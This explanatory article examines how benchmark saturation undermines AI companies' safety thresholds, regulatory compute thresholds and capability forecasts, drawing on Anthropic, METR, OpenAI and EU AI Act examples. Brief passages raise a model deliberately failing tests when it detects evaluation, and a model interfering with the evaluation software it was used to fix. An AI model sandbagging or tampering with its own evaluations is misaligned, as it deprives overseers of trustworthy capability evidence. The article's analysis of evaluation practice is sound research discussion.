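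FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a solution to any of them is valuable in its own right. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

That is a score of 3%, but it can't be read like 3% on an ordinary exam, because nobody knows the highest achievable score and the human baseline is zero by definition. Some of the remaining 66 problems may need only a clever trick, while others may be beyond any method that people or machines will find for decades.

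A problem also stops being a reliable test once someone publishes its solution, because later models may learn it in training. If the makers remove the solved problems, the set becomes harder, and a new model as good as Astra might solve none of the remaining 66 and look worse. Testers can partly avoid this by giving several models the same problems before any solutions are public. They could then tell which model is best now, but not how it compares with next year's models, which will face different problems of unknown difficulty.

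Optimisation tasks can last longer because there is usually room for a better answer. In AlgoTune, models try to make numerical programs run faster, and in PostTrainBench they try to improve other AI models through further training. Epoch AI notes that such tests can remain useful after AI has passed the human baseline. But gains are hard to interpret. Cutting a program's running time from ten seconds to five may be easy, while getting from five to 4.9 takes a real discovery. When scores stop rising, the models may have stopped improving, or their programs may be close to the fastest possible.

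### Time and money

In May 2026, Epoch AI proposed giving up at least one of the four features of classic reasoning tests. The table lists its examples, and the last column adds the main drawback of each choice.

| Feature to give up | Examples from Epoch AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Furniture instructions, video games | Often modest, since one person can make a small test in a week |
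| Short tasks | A long run of card games, a complete C compiler | Long runs and long human baselines |
| Easy marking | A law-review article, a short-story contest | Time from expert judges |
| Experts better than AI | Open mathematics problems, optimisation | Suitable problems, and scores that are hard to interpret |

For work that is hard to mark, Epoch AI suggests using judges who already assess people, as when olympiad coordinators graded AI solutions in 2025. Benchmark builders then don't have to invent a marking scheme, but much of the delay moves from making the test to marking it. A law review, for example, can take months to accept an article, and by then the AI's developer may have released another model.

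Burnham thinks people are too pessimistic about benchmarks. GPQA's builders wrote it in late 2023, before today's reasoning models existed, and he estimates that it wasn't saturated until the winter of 2025. They paid experts to write the questions and attempt one another's, and he considers the two years it lasted well worth that effort. He suggests judging the cost of benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue. Adamczewski expects spending on benchmarks to rise because information about AI becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful. If every other benchmark were saturated, he says, the one team with a working test would have something extremely valuable.

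That last argument would be stronger if the team could charge everyone who benefited. Esposito and Zhang use a model to explain why it often can't, so the team may not get the money without grants or public funding.

Long tasks show how quickly the bill grows. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires

2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours

At an assumed $300 an hour, this comes to $960,000, not counting failed attempts or the cost of creating the tasks. A large AI company could easily afford that, and 100 specialists could finish the work in less than a week.

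The wait is harder to shorten when each task takes months, since a second person can't speed up the first person's attempt without changing what it measures. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. If that rate continued from one working week in November 2026, and METR wanted two attempts at each of 50 tasks as long as the horizon, the work would grow like this:

| Date | Horizon | Hours of human work | Time for one person to finish a task |
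|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 40 hours | 4,000 | 1 week |
| November 2027 | 400 hours | 40,000 | 10 weeks |
| November 2028 | 4,000 hours | 400,000 | Nearly 2 years |

In the 2027 row, horizons would grow by about 55% while people were doing the tasks, and METR could allow for that by choosing longer tasks. In the 2028 row, horizons would grow more than eightyfold, so the test would saturate long before anyone had finished the baseline, whatever the budget.

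This calculation extends a trend that may slow, so it is not a forecast. Testers could also estimate how long tasks would take people, or stop expressing difficulty in human hours. MirrorCode's makers can instead use the size of the program that a model has to rebuild. According to Adamczewski, models had rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines, the hardest programs in the set had around 100,000, and the largest software projects have tens of millions. Because people have already written those programs, a builder can make the test much harder without waiting for anyone to do the tasks again.

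Test builders have no ready supply of tasks that involve choosing a research direction or judging an argument. The tests they can extend most easily therefore consist of precisely specified programming tasks, the kind of work that AI already does best.

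## What happens to safety limits and forecasts that depend on fixed scores?

Some AI companies have promised to take stronger precautions once their models gain certain dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research without people. Before each release, they have to decide whether the new model has gained one. For several years they could often rule this out by pointing to the model's low score on a hard test. Their best models now do well on many of those tests, and a high score is much harder to interpret.

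### How a low score rules out a danger

A low score can be evidence of an upper bound on a system's capability. This argument works only if any dangerous system would pass the test. For example, a model that can't find a known flaw in a simple program almost certainly can't break into a well-defended bank by itself.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that 98 of those and 270 of the harmless models would pass a certain test. Of the 632 models that fail, only two are dangerous, so failing lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 0.3%. Passing raises it to 27%, which is a good reason to investigate but far from proof.

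If harmless models improve until 855 of the 900 pass, a pass leaves the chance of danger at about 10%, the same as before the test. A full score therefore doesn't show whether a model is dangerous or safe. The developer may still believe that a more capable model is more likely to be dangerous, but the test no longer supports that belief.

A model's failure on a benchmark is reassuring only if a dangerous model would have passed. A dangerous model could fail because the tasks are faulty or because the harness keeps it from doing its best. It might also fail on purpose if it can tell that its developer is testing it.

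Better tests can't preserve upper bounds forever, either. If a model really is dangerous, a sound test won't rule the danger out.

### The tests that Claude Opus 4.6 passed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Under its safety policy at the time, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had built a set of research tasks to rule this out, each with a limit below which a model was clearly not capable enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the results.

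| Task | Limit | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times faster, or 427 with an experimental harness |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times faster |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | Score of 12 | About 21 and 22 on two versions |
| Build software that helps a weaker model do a text-based task | Score of 0.9 | 0.975 |
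| Do scaled-down research projects | Score of 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Predict a data series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of the complex checks | 66% |

Opus 4.6 stayed below the limit only on the last two. Anthropic concluded that the model had "saturated most of our automated evaluations" and that they no longer helped rule out AI R&D-4.

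Anthropic uses "saturated" here to mean that the model passed the limit, not that it had little room left to improve. A score of 0.61 leaves plenty of room for better models, and a program can often be made to run faster. The tasks could therefore still distinguish between models after they stopped working as upper bounds. Anthropic set the limits low on purpose so that it could trust any score below them, but this also meant that models reached them early.

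The low-level code results show how much an upper bound can depend on the harness. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. The model fell well short of that speedup with the standard harness but far exceeded it with the experimental one. If Anthropic had set its limit at 300 and tried only the standard harness, it would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't reach the limit.

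The model stayed under the limit on one older test, solving an average of 21.2 out of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, where the limit was 22.5. This test belonged to a lower checkpoint, for which Anthropic had already taken the required precautions. The score is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill being tested, because OpenAI's audit found that many of the SWE-bench problems that models fail are faulty.

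None of this means that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher. The longest tasks in the table would take a person about a week, while a researcher has to keep deciding what to do next for months. Anthropic also looked at how its staff used the model and found real tasks that the model had failed but a new researcher would have found straightforward.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether three months of improvements to the model's software and tools would probably be enough for it to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

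Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reports that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card gives the final result as 0 out of 16.

Anthropic had good reasons to check those five answers. Some conflicted with other things the same people had said, such as that the model couldn't handle a week-long task even with help. But Anthropic didn't question the other 11 in the same way. If some of those respondents had also misread the question, their answers could have gone uncorrected, so the follow-up could only move the result in one direction.

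METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the part of Anthropic's later risk report that relied on this survey. It shows that one of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the model probably fell short and one hadn't answered the question.

METR's more serious objection is that the survey's most sceptical answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, they could all have chosen it, and Anthropic would have reported the same unanimous result. METR also criticised the survey for mentioning the safety level in its title and for putting the key question under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's 2025 trial had already shown that developers can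 badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

Even a reliable survey would have left a gap in the argument because, as METR points out, AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing researchers. Progress might become several times faster if models did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It relied partly on its own testing and partly on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Evidence from months of use is helpful, but it isn't available before a model's release.

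### Acting as if the threshold had been crossed

The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* argues that if a model passes every test for some property, the developer should either presume the model has that property or admit that it needed better tests. The post accuses Anthropic of proceeding "on the basis of vibes".

Anthropic more or less admitted that it needed better tests, but its assumptions in the meantime were more cautious than the objection suggests. Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required a level of security that Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.6, and a written case explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model that pursues bad goals. Anthropic prepared that case anyway, so that it would not have to depend on a difficult and subjective judgment about what the model could do.

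Adopting precautions early is a sensible way to handle an uncertain threshold when the precautions are not too burdensome. The next threshold, AI R&D-5, concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Early adoption would have been harder there because Anthropic expected to need much stronger safeguards but had not worked them out in detail.

Anthropic also changed a limit in its biology tests. In one trial, experts used a model to help them write a laboratory procedure for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning sign. It lowered this to 1.8 after consulting experts, because even a few critical failures would probably stop someone from carrying out the procedure in a real laboratory.

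| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |

The change gave later models more room before they triggered a warning. But none of these groups had reached even the old limit, and Anthropic's reason does not depend on which model took the test. The results in the table are also hard to compare, because the group with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than the group with Opus 4.5 but a day less to work.

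### Measuring the rate of progress instead

Anthropic replaced its whole policy later that month. It announced version 3.0 on 24 February, saying that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) had publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the new version abandons Anthropic's promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risks are acceptable.

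The new policy has a different threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a company can meet it in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, so that one year brings what would have taken two at the earlier rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

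Readers found the original wording ambiguous, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that the doubling refers to AI systems' capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The difference matters because researchers might write code twice as fast but still wait just as long for experiments to finish.

A rate of progress has no ceiling, which is its main advantage over a test score. But someone still has to measure it, usually with benchmarks that the best models haven't saturated. The result is also a ratio between two uncertain rates. If the old and new rates each had an independent error of 15%, the error in the ratio would be

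√(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 21%

These error figures are invented, but the same problem arose in a real case. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the acceleration was below a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. With an error of 21%, the true factor could easily be 1.6 or 2.4. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

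The choice of dates can matter even more. According to *Overview*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the capability trend had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the bend. Anthropic attributed this to advances by human researchers. If that is right, even a factor of 4.3 would not have met the later threshold, which requires AI to have caused a substantial part of the change. Applying that threshold therefore also requires evidence of what caused the speed-up, which no benchmark score can provide.

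Trends also take time to show up. In October 2026, Anthropic warned in its stock-market listing documents that it might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already happened at least once. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

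The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. He adds that readers can't assess the forecast because Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

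Anthropic said at first that it was still evaluating what crossing the threshold would change. Its policy includes plans to record all critical AI development and to use AI to watch for security threats from people and AI systems. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is defined by what a model can do, not by a particular test score. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, which meant that it could not show the model was below the threshold. By the time it released Astra in September, it had declared that the model was at the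 Critical level. A company that takes precautions only after such a declaration treats the model as if it were below the threshold until then.

### Judgment and outside review

Fixed scores restrain a company because it can't easily explain them away. But experts can notice things that a fixed set of tasks leaves out, which is a reason to rely more on their judgment. In Anthropic's survey, employees reported weaknesses in Opus 4.6 that the table of scores didn't show. They said it often missed simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large programs.

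Anthropic has continued to make such comparisons. It judged that Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers and was improving at about the expected rate, and METR's testing supported this. It also judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers. These comparisons are more relevant to the danger than a score on a short programming task, but harder for outsiders to check.

But developers are then judging themselves. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that legal experts think the demands of being a public company could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Anthropic has a trust that can appoint four of its seven directors, which should give some protection, but all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. Many employees also own shares, so staff surveyed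 about whether a model is too capable may lose money if the answer is yes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised at the company's stock-market debut to pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). This promise is broader than a limit on a test score, but a breach would be harder to see because the promise depends on how confident the company feels.

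Outside reviewers reduce this problem, as METR did when it corrected the summary of the survey, but their independence has limits. Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing its review, although it did not do so or redact anything. METR also started its official review in March, a month after the release, so the review could not have affected the decision to release the model.

AI systems now do some of the evaluation as well, which makes outside review more valuable. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to fix the software for the model's own tests. The company thought the risk was low because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals, but acknowledged that a model with such goals could interfere with the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of one of the company's risk assessments. An outside reviewer would want to know how much the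 conclusions depend on work that only Claude has checked.

Amodei has since called for stronger outside control, including mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, in an essay of 30 November 2026 described in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model if they found the risks unacceptable. Independent evaluators would also work inside companies, with access similar to employees'.

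That would fix the problem of timing and most of the conflict of interest, but it would not give the regulators a better test. They would still have to decide how much evidence of safety to demand from a model that passes every test, and a company that disagreed could reasonably ask what result would have satisfied them.

### What EU law fixes in advance

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for training compute, which, unlike a benchmark, has no maximum score for AI systems to reach. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). The developer of such a model has extra duties, including testing it, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents.

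Akhtar and colleagues list Article 51 among the government decisions that benchmarks drive. The article itself contains no benchmark score, however. Benchmarks matter mainly through Annex XIII, which lists what the European Commission should consider when it decides whether to designate a model that is below the computing threshold:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model
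- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computing used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses use it
- the number of registered end users

Because the annex doesn't name any benchmark, the Commission can use whichever tests still work, but developers are less certain where the threshold is. Akhtar and colleagues warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation may go out of date faster than officials can revise them, a problem the EU avoided. They consider saturation most harmful on tests with known validity problems, because people may wrongly think it is settled whether a model has some ability.

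Computing power is a practical threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts and can't change it by choosing a different harness. But it measures only indirectly what a model can do. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in one year would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. A new model could then have the same ability and fall well below a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

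The threshold also becomes less selective as companies use more computing power. If every major new model exceeds it, it no longer helps regulators decide which ones deserve the closest attention. Developers can argue that their model is an exception, but someone still has to assess its capabilities.

The Commission can change both the computing threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The change takes effect sooner only if both say they won't object. A delay of three to six months is tolerable for a computing threshold, but it would be a serious problem if the law named a particular benchmark, because a benchmark can now saturate in about that time.

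### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Anthropic's threshold can depend on expected progress, so it matters how well people forecast AI progress. Forecasts of benchmark scores are useful here because anyone can check them later.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, the set of competition problems. The best model at the time scored about 7% on MATH. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model reached 50% in June 2022, about three years earlier than they had forecast.

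The forecasters greatly underestimated how fast MATH scores would rise, and MMLU scores also beat their forecast, but progress on recognising deliberately altered images was slower than they expected. The results are also little help in interpreting a score of 50% on MATH, since someone could have predicted Minerva's score exactly and still been wrong about whether the model would be useful to mathematicians.

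The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems, the median forecast was 14%, but AI systems scored 33%.

When a benchmark score reaches 33% against a forecast of 14%, how far behind the forecasters were depends on the benchmark's steepness. By the logistic formula used earlier for the ECI, a rise from 14% to 33% requires a capability gain of 1.11 divided by the steepness. With a steepness of 0.3, this is 3.7 ECI points, or about three months of progress at 15 points a year. If the benchmark were as gradual as WeirdML, with a steepness of 0.08, it would be almost 14 points, or about 11 months. The number of months is more useful for planning safety measures than the gap in percentage points.

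These forecasting errors give some reason to act before a threshold's forecast date is close. If a company needs six months to prepare its safeguards and its forecasts tend to place thresholds nine months too late, it should start 15 months before the forecast date. But a forecaster can overcorrect, and errors on benchmarks where progress was unexpectedly fast may not carry over to forecasts of other abilities.

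### Metaculus's question about weakly general AI

A forecast can also become hard to interpret because its criterion is old. The forecasting website Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will be publicly known. To qualify, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots
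- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge
- do better than three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admission test, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge from its images and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play

When Metaculus opened the question in 2020, its criteria seemed to cover a reasonable range of abilities. Several are no longer good signs of progress. Even two of the Winograd challenge's designers now give less weight to passing it, and language models have done well on school mathematics for years.

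Benchmark scores kept rising after 2023, yet the median forecast date moved later, reaching August 2028 by July 2026. A median date can move later just because time passes and the event hasn't happened, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress disappointed the forecasters. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in each of the next ten years, so the median is the end of year five. If two years pass without the event, the remaining chances are spread evenly over years three to ten. The median is then the end of year six, although the forecaster has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet.

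The details of the criteria may matter more. A company has little reason to test its best model in the format of a defunct chatbot contest, or to prove that the model's training data included fewer than ten SAT exams. The SAT condition is hard for language models to meet because developers train them on much of the public internet. A system could be far more capable than the question's writers had in mind and still not meet the criteria.

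Forecasters therefore have to predict both when a system will have these abilities and when someone will demonstrate them in the required way. The median date doesn't separate the two. Metaculus was right not to rewrite the criteria partway through, since people had already made predictions based on them. It could keep the old question open and add a new one about the abilities people now care about, though the answers would not be comparable.
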